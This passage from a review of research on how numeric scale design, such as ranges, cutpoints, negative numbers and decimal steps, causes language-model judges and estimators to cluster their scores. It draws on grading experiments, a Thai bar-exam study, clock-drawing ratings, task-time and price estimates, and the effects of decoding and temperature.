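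Switching from a scale of 0 to 5 to the other twelve scales moved 14.2% of converted scores by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. The scale from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 24.0% by more than 10 points, and lowered the average on Arena-Hard from 97.4 to 89.9 and on AIME from 70.7 to 65.7. But a scale from −5 to 2 raised the average on GPQA from 77.5 to 80.0, so a single correction for "unusual scales" would not work.

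In a further experiment, the researchers varied the endpoints of the range. The table shows eight of these ranges. Its last column gives the share of answers whose converted score differed by more than 10 points from their score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Range offered | Most common score | Share of all scores | Converted score | Moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.0 | 82.1% | 100 | 14.2% |
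| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |
| 2.11 to 2.85 | 2.85 | 43.8% | 100 | 14.5% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 | 15.9% |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 4.07 | 38.9% | 100 | 12.4% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |

In the bottom two rows, both ends of the range moved up by 0.2 and the answers stayed the same, but the most common score was still the round number 7.0, not the new top of the range. Many answers that had received full marks therefore dropped to 80.

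When the range was 1.3 to 2.04, more than half of all scores were exactly 2.04, the top of the range, and a smaller cluster fell at the round number 2.0. Similarly, 4.07 was more common than 4.0 in the range from 3.33 to 4.07. When the researchers set the range at 0.74 to 15.74, 42.0% of scores were 15.74, which is not a round number. Many of these answers may have deserved full marks, but most of them did not get 7.2 when the range was 6.2 to 7.2.

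Kim and colleagues conclude that scores become unstable when the numbers the judge favours do not line up with the ends of the range. This describes the pattern well, but it does not explain why the judge favoured 7.0 over 7.2 but 4.07 over 4.0. A simple trade-off between edges and round numbers would predict the reverse, because 7.0 is a fifth of the range below its maximum and 4.0 is less than a tenth below. The number of decimal places might matter. The two maximums the judge did not favour, 4.7 and 7.2, have one decimal place, while every other non-round maximum in this experiment has two, but two exceptions are too few to settle the question.

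The last column of the table counts changes of more than 10 points, and the 59.2% figure is fragile because some changes may fall exactly on that threshold. In the range from 3.7 to 4.7, a score of 4.6 converts to exactly 90. If the same answer got full marks on the reference scale, the difference is exactly 10 points, and tiny rounding errors in the computation can determine whether it counts as "more than 10". In the range from 3.33 to 4.07, a score of 4.0 converts to 90.5 and would not count as a large change from full marks, so the low figure there does not mean that round numbers were rare. The 81.5% figure is more secure because a drop from 100 to 80 is well past the threshold.

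The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. One listed every permitted score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. With the second change, the judge gave 7.2 to 95.4% of answers on MATH-500, and the share of answers whose scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where answers are not simply right or wrong, the judge gave 7.2 to 24.2% of answers, and 71.6% still differed by more than 10 points. The list alone did worse on Arena-Hard, where the judge gave 7.2 to only 3.0% of answers.

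The judge readily produced 7.2 once the prompt specified when to use it. This suggests that an unclear maximum was part of the problem, in addition to any bias toward 7.0. This remedy has no direct equivalent for a band of hours.

The language of the prompt also affected the scores. In the range from 0.74 to 1.48, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 33.9% of answers when the grading prompt was in English, 21.9% in Korean, 14.3% in Chinese and 38.7% in Japanese. The graded answers were always in English and the digits did not change, so a general preference for certain digits cannot explain these differences by itself.

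#### Differences between models

Kim and colleagues tested seventeen judges on the GPQA and AIME answers, comparing the 0-to-5 scale with the 0.74-to-1.48 scale. Changing the scale moved 5.3% of scores by more than 10 points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 22.7% for GPT-5-mini. For two older Meta models, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 94.0% and 99.1%.

Judges that were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones were generally steadier, but larger models were not always steadier than smaller ones. The smallest of three Qwen3 models, with 8 billion parameters, had a rate of 15.7%, while the largest, with 32 billion, had a rate of 21.0%. Replacing one judge with another may therefore change the effect of the scale.

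Rankings were much more stable than scores. GPT-5-mini graded answers from eight models on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard, using six scales. On Arena-Hard, using a scale from 0.74 to 1.48 instead of 0 to 5 lowered the models' averages by 9.8 points, but the order of the eight models was the same on every scale. A developer who only wants to know which model is best might not notice the shift, but it matters when the numbers themselves need to be right, as when someone adds up estimated hours.

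### Negative numbers and finer steps

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) studied other features of a scale in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*. They had models rate 1,700 sentences from American news articles for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash.

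Each model used sixteen scales. Half allowed decimals and half allowed only whole numbers. Each scale had 3, 5, 11 or 21 whole-number points and was either *signed* (centred on zero, such as −5 to 5) or *unsigned* (no negative numbers, such as 0 to 10). The researchers compared pairs of scales that differed in only one of these features.

Changing one feature moved converted scores by about 10 points out of 100 on average. To see whether such shifts would alter a conclusion, the researchers divided the converted range into equal thirds for low, middle and high. About one text in five changed category. The share was 8% to 10% for sentiment, 13% to 15% for political leaning and 29% to 40% for toxicity, depending on the feature.

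Including negative numbers in the scale had the largest effect. When decimals were allowed, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the high-toxicity category on signed scales and 12% to 22% on unsigned ones. Jo and colleagues think the models treated zero as "not toxic" on signed scales, even though the instructions reserved the lowest score for comments with no toxicity.

Arithmetic shows how that would inflate the high category. Let t be a comment's toxicity, from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model that starts at zero gives the comment a score of t, which converts to 50 × (1 + t) on a scale from 0 to 100. The high category starts at 66.7, so the comment enters it once t passes one third. On a scale from 0 to 10, t has to pass two thirds. A comment with t = 0.5 therefore counts as extremely toxic on the first scale and moderately toxic on the second.

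Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating scales*, found that people use the numbers on a scale to work out what its verbal labels mean. With the same labels at the ends, respondents chose the lower half less often when the numbers ran from −5 to 5 than when they ran from 0 to 10. They took a negative number at the low end to mean the opposite of the quality being rated, and a zero to mean its absence.

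The experiment cannot show which toxicity figure is right. Human labels put 43% of the comments in the high category, which is closer to the signed result. But the labels record the proportion of annotators who called a comment toxic, so a comment that everyone finds mildly toxic would get the highest possible label. Jo and colleagues recommend unsigned scales for qualities that run from absent to strong, because a negative amount of toxicity is hard to interpret.

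#### How much of the movement comes from the scale

Some of the 10-point average movement would occur even if the scale had no effect on the model's judgement. If converted scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, rounding them to the three values of a 3-point scale would move them by 12.5 points on average. This is close to the 14.6 points the researchers measured when they switched between decimals and whole numbers. On a 21-point scale, rounding would explain only about 1.3 of the 7.8 points measured.

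Rounding can also move a score into another of the three categories. A converted score of 30 is in the low category, but the nearest value on a 3-point scale is 50, which is in the middle one. If scores were evenly spread, rounding alone would move about one text in six to another category. The researchers set the category boundaries after the models had answered, so the boundaries could not have influenced the models' answers.

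Some scores would have changed even on an identical scale, because Jo and colleagues ran the three open models at a temperature of 1.0, which lets answers vary between attempts. But random changes largely cancel out in a share computed from 5,000 comments. They could not plausibly turn 22% into 47%, so the toxicity shares are stronger evidence than the average movement of individual scores.

Detailed grading criteria hardly helped. In half of the runs, the prompt included a rubric that divided each quality into aspects, such as insults, threats and profanity for toxicity, and described low, middling and high evidence for each aspect. The rubric changed the average movement by less than one point out of 100. This partly answers the question about written criteria that Kim and colleagues left open. However, the rubrics did not define every number, so a full description of each band might still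 work better. More reasoning before the answer also helped only slightly.

Even on scales that allowed decimals, the models' scores clustered at whole numbers and at the midpoint. For political leaning, 44% to 67% of sentences fell in the middle category. This is weak evidence that models naturally tend to choose the middle, because the prompt told them to use the midpoint when a sentence's leaning was absent or unclear.

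### Round numbers in older and newer models

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had already documented a preference for round numbers in two earlier models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They collected 64,000 ratings that the models gave to news summaries on a scale from 1 to 100. The models gave scores of 90 and 95 far more often than neighbouring scores such as 92. Ratings also peaked at other multiples of 5, and almost none fell between 1 and 60.

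They also had GPT-4 rate the same summaries on several scales and compared the results with expert ratings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.339 for a scale from 1 to 5, 0.428 for 1 to 10 and 0.383 for 1 to 100. Going from 10 to 100 possible scores made GPT-4's ratings look more precise but agree slightly less with the experts'.

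The best number of steps seems to depend on the task. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) got the best results with a scale from 0 to 20 when models rated their own confidence, and also found clustering around the boundaries. In the political-leaning test by Jo and colleagues, models that used whole numbers agreed better with the news outlets' known leaning on a 3-point scale than on a 21-point scale.

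Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024), in *CBEVAL*, had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. It gave multiples of 5 more often than other scores, and 65 most often. Stureborg and colleagues saw scores in the 90s instead, so knowing that models tend to give round numbers is not enough to predict which round number will be most common. The essay test used only one scale, so it could not separate the effect of the range from the effect of the essays.

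Another of their experiments is more relevant to the choice of cutpoints. They asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between two stocks and told it that one of them lost money a certain percentage of the time. The probability of choosing that stock had prominent peaks at multiples of 10, although it should have fallen steadily as the percentage rose from 0 to 100. Round numbers in a question can affect the answer even when the answer is not a number, and researchers usually place cutpoints at round numbers.

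Models from 2025 and 2026 still tend to give round numbers. GPT-5-mini returned to 7.0 when the maximum was 7.2, and the five models that Jo and colleagues tested favoured whole numbers even when decimals were allowed. But GPT-5-mini also gave 2.04, 4.07 and 15.74 more often than any round alternative. Researchers testing newer models therefore have to consider the stated range as well as the familiar numbers inside it.

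### From a chosen band to a number

Stureborg and colleagues came closest to a two-step question when they asked GPT-4 for four ratings of a summary in a single reply. The first was for coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and the second for consistency (whether the summary matched the facts in the article). The correlation between these two ratings was 0.979 for GPT-4 and 0.315 for humans, so GPT-4's second rating added almost no information to its first.

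The order of the ratings also affected their quality. GPT-3.5's agreement with experts on coherence was 0.400 when it rated coherence first, 0.359 when it rated it third, and 0.368 when it rated it fourth. Evidently, an earlier answer can strongly affect a later one in the same reply. A two-step question is meant to have some effect of this kind, since the number should lie inside the chosen band. It would be a problem if the number depended on the band's edges when it should depend on the task.

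None of these experiments moves the cutpoints of a two-step question or compares a model's two-step numbers with its answers to a direct question. The experiments with models used a single range, so the effect of an inner cutpoint remains untested.

They also leave open whether it matters that the model chooses the band itself. A researcher could test this by telling the model that a task takes between 1 and 4 hours, then comparing its estimates with those it gives after choosing that band itself for the same task. If the estimates clustered at 1 and 4 to the same degree in both cases, the stated range would be enough to explain the clustering. If they clustered more after the model's own choice, making the choice would have increased the clustering.

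The existing experiments also don't show whether two-step or direct questions give more accurate estimates. A two-step question might produce obvious spikes at the cutpoints and still be more accurate, if choosing a band first prevented some very large errors. It might also produce a smooth spread of numbers that bore little relation to the true times.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that moving the cutpoints could have mixed effects. If a researcher changed a band from "1 to 4 hours" to "1 to 4.7 hours", the cluster at 4 might stay there, move to 4.7, or move to a value such as 4.5. One new set of cutpoints might produce a strong edge effect and another none, as 2.04 and 7.2 did for the same judge and the same answers.

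## Score distributions in real grading and measurement work

Most researchers who use a model to grade or measure use only one scale, so their data can show where the numbers cluster but not where they would have fallen on a different scale. The Thai bar examination study comes closest to a two-step question, because each of its 26 models assigned a tier and then a score within that tier's range.

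### Tiers and scores in the Thai bar examination

Under the Thai grading regulation, a grade depends on both whether the final answer agrees with the official one and how good the reasoning is. The last column of this table adds the midpoint of each range.

| Tier | Final answer | Reasoning | Permitted scores | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | unusable | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | somewhat acceptable | 1 to 2 | 1.5 |
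| 3 | wrong | good | 2 to 4 | 3 |
| 4 | correct | unusable | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | correct | somewhat acceptable | 2 to 5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | correct | acceptable | 5 to 6 | 5.5 |
| 7 | correct | good | 7 to 8 | 7.5 |
| 8 | correct | very good | 9 to 10 | 9.5 |

Akarajaradwong and colleagues told each model to reply with the tier, then the score, then a paragraph of justification, so the score came before any written reasoning.

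Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave 3.5 to nine of the 15 answers that all three examiners had graded, and 7.5 to the other six. Across the full set of 150 answers, its only other scores were a few 1.5s and 5.5s. Its justifications were coherent legal analyses. The researchers conclude that it could reason about the answers but had reduced the scale to something like pass and fail.

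They also point out that Haiku gave none of the 15 answers a score between 4 and 7, where they place most of them. All four of its scores are exact midpoints: 1.5 for tier 2, 3.5 for tier 5, 5.5 for tier 6 and 7.5 for tier 7. Haiku seems to default to the middle of the band rather than its edges.

All four scores end in .5, so a simpler habit of giving half points would explain them almost as well. Tiers 2, 6 and 7 each contain only one such score, the midpoint, so a model with this habit would always give the midpoint in those tiers. In tier 5 it could give 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5, with a one-in-three chance of giving the midpoint. Haiku may also have imitated a sample reply in the paper's appendix, which gives tier 7 and a score of 7.5, if that reply was part of the prompt.

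Tier 3 could distinguish between the first two explanations, because its midpoint is a whole number. A model that defaulted to midpoints would give tier-3 answers a 3, while one that tended to give half points would give them 2.5 or 3.5. Haiku never gave a 3 in 150 answers. Either it never put an answer in tier 3, or some of its 3.5s belong to that tier and aren't midpoints.

The tiers that Haiku returned would settle this, but the paper reports Haiku's scores without them, and the released dataset contains only human scores. At least two of the 3.5s probably come from tier 5, because Haiku gave them to answers whose conclusions all three examiners accepted as correct, and tier 5 is the only tier for correct conclusions that permits 3.5.

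Haiku's choice of tier also lost information. Haiku never used tiers 1, 4 or 8, because answers in those tiers must score at most 1 or at least 9, and it gave no such scores. One answer got a 9 from all three examiners and at most 7.5 from Haiku. Tier 7 stops at 8, so a better choice of number within it could not have closed that gap.

The usual summary statistics would not reveal this problem, but a count of how many different scores Haiku gave does. Haiku's average on the 15 answers was 5.1, within the range of the examiners' averages, which ran from 4.67 to 6.33. The standard deviation of its scores was about 2 points, also within the examiners' range.

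### Edges and whole numbers

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also report all 15 scores from each of three larger models and from each examiner. From 5 upwards, each tier is one point wide, so every whole number is an edge and every permitted half point is a midpoint. This table counts the scores at edges and at midpoints.

| Grader | Scores of 5 or more | On an edge | On a midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
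| Three examiners together | 35 | 34 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The examiners' remaining score was 6.5, which no tier permits.

The human examiners' scores cluster at band edges by far the most, but a preference for whole numbers is enough to explain this, since 44 of their 45 scores were whole numbers. The same applies to Gemini, which gave 13 whole numbers out of 15. When bands are narrow and have whole-number edges, attraction to the edges and a preference for whole numbers produce the same data.

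The three larger models together put 21 of their 35 higher scores (60%) on an edge, slightly below the two in three expected from random choice within a one-point tier. This gives no sign that the printed ranges drew scores to their edges, but 35 scores for 15 answers are too few to reveal a small effect.

The wider tiers are more informative because they contain whole numbers that are not edges. The three larger models gave ten scores below 5: eight 4s and two 4.5s. The paper names the tier for two of the 4s, which Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini gave to the same answer. Both models chose tier 5, where 4 is neither an edge nor the midpoint.

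One examiner also gave that answer a 4, but the researchers place this examiner's score in tier 3, which has a top score of 4. The same score on the same answer was therefore at the edge of a tier for this examiner and inside a tier for two other graders.

For the other 22 models, the paper gives averages and a few individual scores. GPT-5.4 Mini gave 8, 8 and 7.5 to the three answers the examiners had disagreed on, while GPT-5.4 Nano gave 1, 5.5 and 0.5. Haiku's extreme pattern may be unusual, but it is impossible to tell from averages how many of the 22 had milder versions of it.

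#### How much the second step adds

The researchers had the three larger models grade the 15 answers three more times, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. Claude 4.6 Opus's scores did not vary. The average standard deviation of scores for the same answer was 0.25 points for Gemini and 0.39 points for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Picking at random among 7, 7.5 and 8 gives a standard deviation of 0.41. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores varied between runs by about that much, as if it had always chosen the same tier and then picked a number within it at random. Part of this variation comes from one answer on which its scores varied much more, and some may come from changes of tier. Even so, a half-point difference between two of its scores is weak evidence that one essay is better.

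Another of their experiments removed the grading regulation, including the tiers, from the prompt. Agreement among the three models fell from 0.77 to 0.57 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. GPT-5.4 Pro's average score rose by 0.87 points.

This is close to a comparison between a two-step question and an open one. If the printed ranges made answers cluster at their edges, scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 should have become less common once the ranges were removed. The paper reports agreement and averages for these runs, but not how often each score occurred. The comparison would also be imperfect, because removing the regulation removed the grading criteria as well as the ranges.

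### Scales whose ends fill up

Human graders can put almost every item at one end of a scale. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores that three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature gave to 30 essays, six by students and 24 by four language models. The graders used 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

Three graders each scored 24 model-written essays, giving 72 ratings for each criterion. All 72 ratings for spelling and related conventions were at the maximum, as were 70 of the 72 for whether the style suited an argumentative essay.

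The style criterion described only two scores, which helps to explain why the ratings fell on so few values, but not why nearly all of them fell on the higher of the two. Language models seldom misspell words, so the model-written essays may have deserved full marks for spelling. The graders' expectations could also have contributed. Before helping to write the criteria, the graders had seen which essays in an earlier set came from models, and they recorded a guess about the source of each essay while scoring it.

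Coarse descriptions alone did not make the graders agree. The criteria for creativity and natural Korean phrasing also had only a few levels, but the graders disagreed much more about them. The reliability of the three graders' average, where 1 means complete agreement, was 0.231 for natural phrasing and 0.821 for the total score.

The cluster of scores at the maximum still affected the comparison. Model-written essays scored 18.35 points higher on average than student essays, and spelling and style accounted for 8.19 of those points. Every model-written essay got full marks for spelling, so the 4.72-point gap on that criterion equals the average number of marks students lost. A scale with more room at the top might have shown a larger gap, or differences among the four models.

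### Scales whose ends stay empty

The reverse happened when models graded drawings of clocks. Doctors ask patients to draw a clock showing ten past eleven as a quick check for cognitive impairment, and score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave 597 such drawings to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, with a prompt that described all six scores.

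The researchers chose 100 drawings for each human score from 1 to 5, and the 97 available for a score of 0. A grader who agreed with the humans would have used all six scores about equally often. The models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that humans had scored 5.

Some movement towards the middle is inevitable, because a grader's errors can only be too low on a drawing that deserves 5 and too high on one that deserves 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on human-scored clocks. GPT-5 made errors towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings, against 25.6% for the trained model. This suggests that GPT-5 had an additional tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

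The evidence for avoidance is better at the bottom of the scale than at the top. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only two that deserved a 1, so it evidently reserved the score for clear cases. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues take the 26 as proof that GPT-5 could give the top score. The same figures suggest that it could hardly tell the two groups apart. If so, difficulty distinguishing the drawings explains the missing 5s as well as avoidance does.

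The prompt also mattered. When the researchers added 30 scored examples, five for each score, GPT-5 recognised 52% of the best drawings instead of 22%, and 41% of the worst instead of 35%. When they removed the medical language instead, it recognised 5% of the best. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to the models because neither change removed it, but GPT-5 recognised about ten times as many of the best drawings with the examples as it did without the medical language.

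These errors lowered the average across the 597 drawings by only 0.005 points, because the 57 increases and 60 decreases nearly cancelled out. They also didn't change who was counted as impaired. The study's cutoff was a score of 3 or less, and changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 doesn't cross it. But a rule that sent everyone with less than full marks for further tests would send 78 of the 100 people with the best drawings.

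#### Why an end is different from a cutpoint

The clock scores seem to contradict the grading experiments of Kim and colleagues, in which GPT-5-mini gave full marks to most answers on a scale with the same endpoints. The models and tasks differed, but together the results suggest that models are unlikely to consistently favour or avoid the ends of a scale. Scores just inside the end can also be common, as with the 8s given to political texts on a 1-to-9 scale.

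The clock results may be more relevant to which band a model chooses than to where it places estimates within a band. A model that avoided extreme categories would underuse "under 1 hour" and the top band, so tasks would end up in the wrong bands before the model gave any numbers. Haiku's failure to use the lowest and highest Thai tiers fits this pattern. But a model that is reluctant to call a drawing perfect has no reason to avoid an inner cutpoint such as 4 hours, so the clock results do not predict that it will avoid the edges of a middle band.

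### Prices

Companies that study how people use AI often have a model estimate the value of work from a record of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and calibrated the estimates against real job postings. The average estimate rose by 27% over the period.

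The main text of Anthropic's study reports averages and percentage changes, but no distribution of prices. It doesn't describe the pricing question as having two steps, and it reports no clustering, so the study is not evidence of a band-boundary artefact. Its advice on reading the prices is still useful. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the estimates come from a fuzzy match between sessions and job postings, and that they are meant to show relative differences between sessions, because a comparison removes any consistent bias.

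That reasoning works if every price is off by the same percentage. If every price were 30% too low, a 27% rise would still appear as 27%. Clustering can break this condition, because clustered prices move in jumps.

Suppose a model could answer only $100, $400 or $1,600, and it priced every session at $100 in October. If 9% of sessions moved up to $400 by April, the average would rise to $127, which is also a 27% increase. The true value of those sessions might have risen by only a few dollars, just enough to cross from one band to the next. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's prices behaved like this, but a list of the most common prices in each month would be needed to rule it out, because a comparison over time would not.

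The rise was 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. An error that affected only one kind of work could not explain all three increases. But the same model priced all the sessions, so a tendency in its pricing could affect every group.

Anthropic also uses bands when it compares beginners with experts, matching sessions in the same band of estimated value. If many prices sit exactly on a boundary, the rule for assigning them to a band determines which sessions count as similar. Researchers can check whether this affects the result by moving the boundaries slightly and repeating the comparison.

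### Hours

Anthropic's earlier estimates of time saved came from an open-ended question, so they can show a preference for round numbers but not an effect of bands. METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 made by its own staff. Four people estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated eight more from the resulting code changes and related discussions.

The model's estimates and the human ones had a correlation of 0.83 on a log scale. METR compares this with figures Anthropic had reported, which were 0.67 for humans and 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The comparison is loose, because correlations depend on how much the tasks vary in length, and 34 estimates is a small sample.

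More importantly for clustering, a high correlation is compatible with a model that answers with nothing but band edges. Suppose there are m bands, each edge is a fixed multiple of the one before, and the tasks spread evenly across them on a logarithmic scale. If the model always gives the lower edge of the correct band, the correlation between the logarithms of its answers and of the true times is

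√(1 − 1/m²)

With three bands (15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, and 4 to 16 hours), the correlation is 0.94. This hypothetical model uses only three numbers and gives no information about differences within a band, but its correlation is still higher than the 0.83 that METR found.

A model that always gives the lower edge of a band would also do well on METR's other measure, the average gap between model and human estimates, which was a factor of two to three for GPT-5. If each band's upper edge is four times its lower edge, this model's estimates are too low by a factor of between one and four, with a geometric mean of two. METR did not design either statistic to detect clustering, and neither can detect it.

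The instructions for an estimate can affect it more than rounding does. METR told GPT-5 that, when an AI agent had produced a long design document, it should estimate the time a person would need to reach the design, excluding the time to write such detailed documentation. Including the writing time could easily add hours. If estimates shifted between two versions of a prompt, a researcher would have to rule out a change of this kind before attributing the shift to the bands.

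### Shares of work and success

A study can also ask a model for a level instead of an exact number and report the share of items above a threshold. For example, Anthropic had Claude rate the evidence that something had gone wrong in each of its programming sessions, on a scale where the top rating, 5, meant several strong signals. Anthropic counted a session as having hit trouble if the rating was above 3.

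Every answer here falls on a printed level because the scale has no other values, so clustering on those levels is uninformative. The important questions are how many sessions are close calls between 3 and 4, and whether the model favours either level. If a new version of the model rated 5% of all sessions 4 instead of 3, the share counted as in trouble would rise by 5 percentage points even if the sessions were identical.

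Anthropic checked some of Claude's labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. It also reports that its ratings agreed with a stronger model's in most sessions. The first check is more convincing because the records do not depend on a model's judgement, while two models could agree because they share a bias. The first check also concerns a question with a fairly clear answer, whereas it is much harder to verify whether a session's problems deserve a 3 or a 4. Anthropic has not reported clustering at that threshold.

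Its measure of who makes the decisions instead comes from counting. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself, so it was not asked to choose a percentage or a band. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

### When a cluster is real

Scores can cluster at a cutpoint even when every value is correct, because a percentage calculated from a small count can take only a few values. Anthropic found that Claude took about 16 actions per instruction in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions. In a session with five planning decisions, Claude's share can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. If Claude made four of the five, its share is exactly 80%, so the session is excluded from that group. A chart of sessions with five decisions would show a spike at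 every multiple of 20.

Price estimates could also cluster because real prices do. If clients advertise many freelance jobs at $500, a model estimating a job's price on that market should often answer $500, and removing the cluster would make its estimates worse. As with tasks that really take 1 or 4 hours, we would need the true values to tell this model from one that answers $500 whenever it is unsure.

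The clock study could distinguish these cases because it had a human score for every drawing and had selected equal numbers of drawings at each score. Without those scores, the surplus of 4s might have meant that most patients drew clocks with small faults. Anthropic has no such reference for the value of a session, and METR's human figures are themselves estimates.

Human reference scores cluster too. In the Thai study, Haiku's scores on the 15 answers were all 3.5 or 7.5, while the examiners almost always gave whole numbers, so an exact comparison would show that Haiku never agreed with an examiner. A model that tended to give whole numbers would match them more often, even if it were no better at judging the essays. For durations, a timer avoids this problem if the person doing the task starts and stops it and doesn't fill in a rounded figure afterwards.

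## What token probabilities and internal representations say about the causes

A chart of answers shows only the numbers a model wrote. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, researchers can also read the probability of every number the model could have written, and examine or alter its internal calculations. Most published work of this kind is on tasks such as picking a number from a range, which are simpler than a two-step question, but it can still show which causes of clustering are realistic.

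### Five mechanisms and their predictions

When a model has chosen the band "30 to 50 percent" and must give a number inside it, at least five mechanisms could make its answers cluster. These mechanisms would produce different results if the researcher changed the band to "33 to 52 percent".

| Mechanism | Clusters for 30 to 50 | Clusters for 33 to 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying numbers from the prompt | 30 and 50 | 33 and 52 |
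| Preferring round numbers | 30, 40 and 50 | 40 and 50 |
| Giving the most probable number instead of the average | one value | one value, perhaps a different one |
| Hedging between two bands | the edge next to the rival band | the edge next to the rival band |
| Having no information beyond the band | a default, such as 40 | a default, such as 42 or 43 |

A model that hedges between two bands, such as 30 to 50 and 50 to 70, gives a number near 50. If an item's description is enough to choose a band but not a more precise value, the model gives every item in that band the same default number.

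When a model always gives the most probable number, it amplifies small preferences created by other mechanisms. For example, a weak tendency to copy a band's lower edge might make that number only slightly more probable than the others, but the model would then write it every time, producing a large cluster of estimates there.

### How many probabilities become one answer

Suppose the model gives these probabilities to five numbers in the band:

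| Number | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The most probable answer is 30, and the probability-weighted average is 37.75. Which is better depends on the penalty for errors. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) restates the standard rule: the average is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error, the median if it grows in proportion to the error, and the most probable value if only an exact hit counts.

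Suppose 1,000 items have these same probabilities, and the true values occur at those rates. A model that always writes the most probable number answers 30 for every item, so its average is 7.75 points too low. A model that samples its answers from these probabilities answers 30 about 350 times, and its average is close to 37.75, although many individual answers are wrong.

A setting called *temperature* controls which of these happens. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

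| Temperature | Share of answers at 30 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 35.6 |
| 1 | 35% | 37.75 |
| 2 | 27% | 38.9 |

Researchers often choose a low temperature because it makes results repeatable. In this example it also makes the spike taller and the average worse.

The temperature table treats each number as one token, which is true only of some models. According to *Benford's Curse* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B can put several digits in one token, while Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B write one digit at a time. At a temperature near zero, a model that writes one digit at a time picks the most probable first digit and then the most probable second digit, which does not always produce the most probable number.

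For example, suppose the probabilities of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 are 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.34. The most probable number is 50. But the first digit is 4 with probability 0.36 and 5 with probability 0.34, so the model writes 4, then 0. The upper edge is at a disadvantage because 50 is the only whole number in the band that starts with 5, whereas 30 shares its first digit with nine others. This arithmetic alone, without any effect of the items, could make piles at the lower edge larger than piles at the upper edge.

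### Training that concentrates the probabilities

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text first, which produces a *base model*, and then train it to follow requests, which is called *instruction tuning*. If instruction tuning raised the probability of 30 in the example from 0.35 to 0.90 and shrank the others in proportion, the average would fall from 37.75 to 31.2, close to the most likely answer. A low temperature, by contrast, doesn't change the model's own probabilities, so a researcher who can read them can still calculate 37.75.

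*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* measured this kind of sharpening in open models of up to 8 billion parameters by calculating the exact probability of each number in response to a prompt for a random integer. Instruction tuning made the probabilities less even in all 15 pairs of models that could be compared. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, it raised the probability of 17 from 3.1% to 99.96% when the range was 1 to 30. The favourite varied between models, and the base model's preferences did not predict it. In Qwen3 1.7B, the probability of 17 fell from 17.8% to 0.04%, and 15 became the favourite.

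Raising the temperature has little effect when one number has nearly all the probability. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) asked several models for a number from 1 to 10, 100 times per setting. Mistral 7B's answers barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0. GPT-4o-mini, prompted in Chinese, went from one distinct answer to six different ones as the temperature rose.

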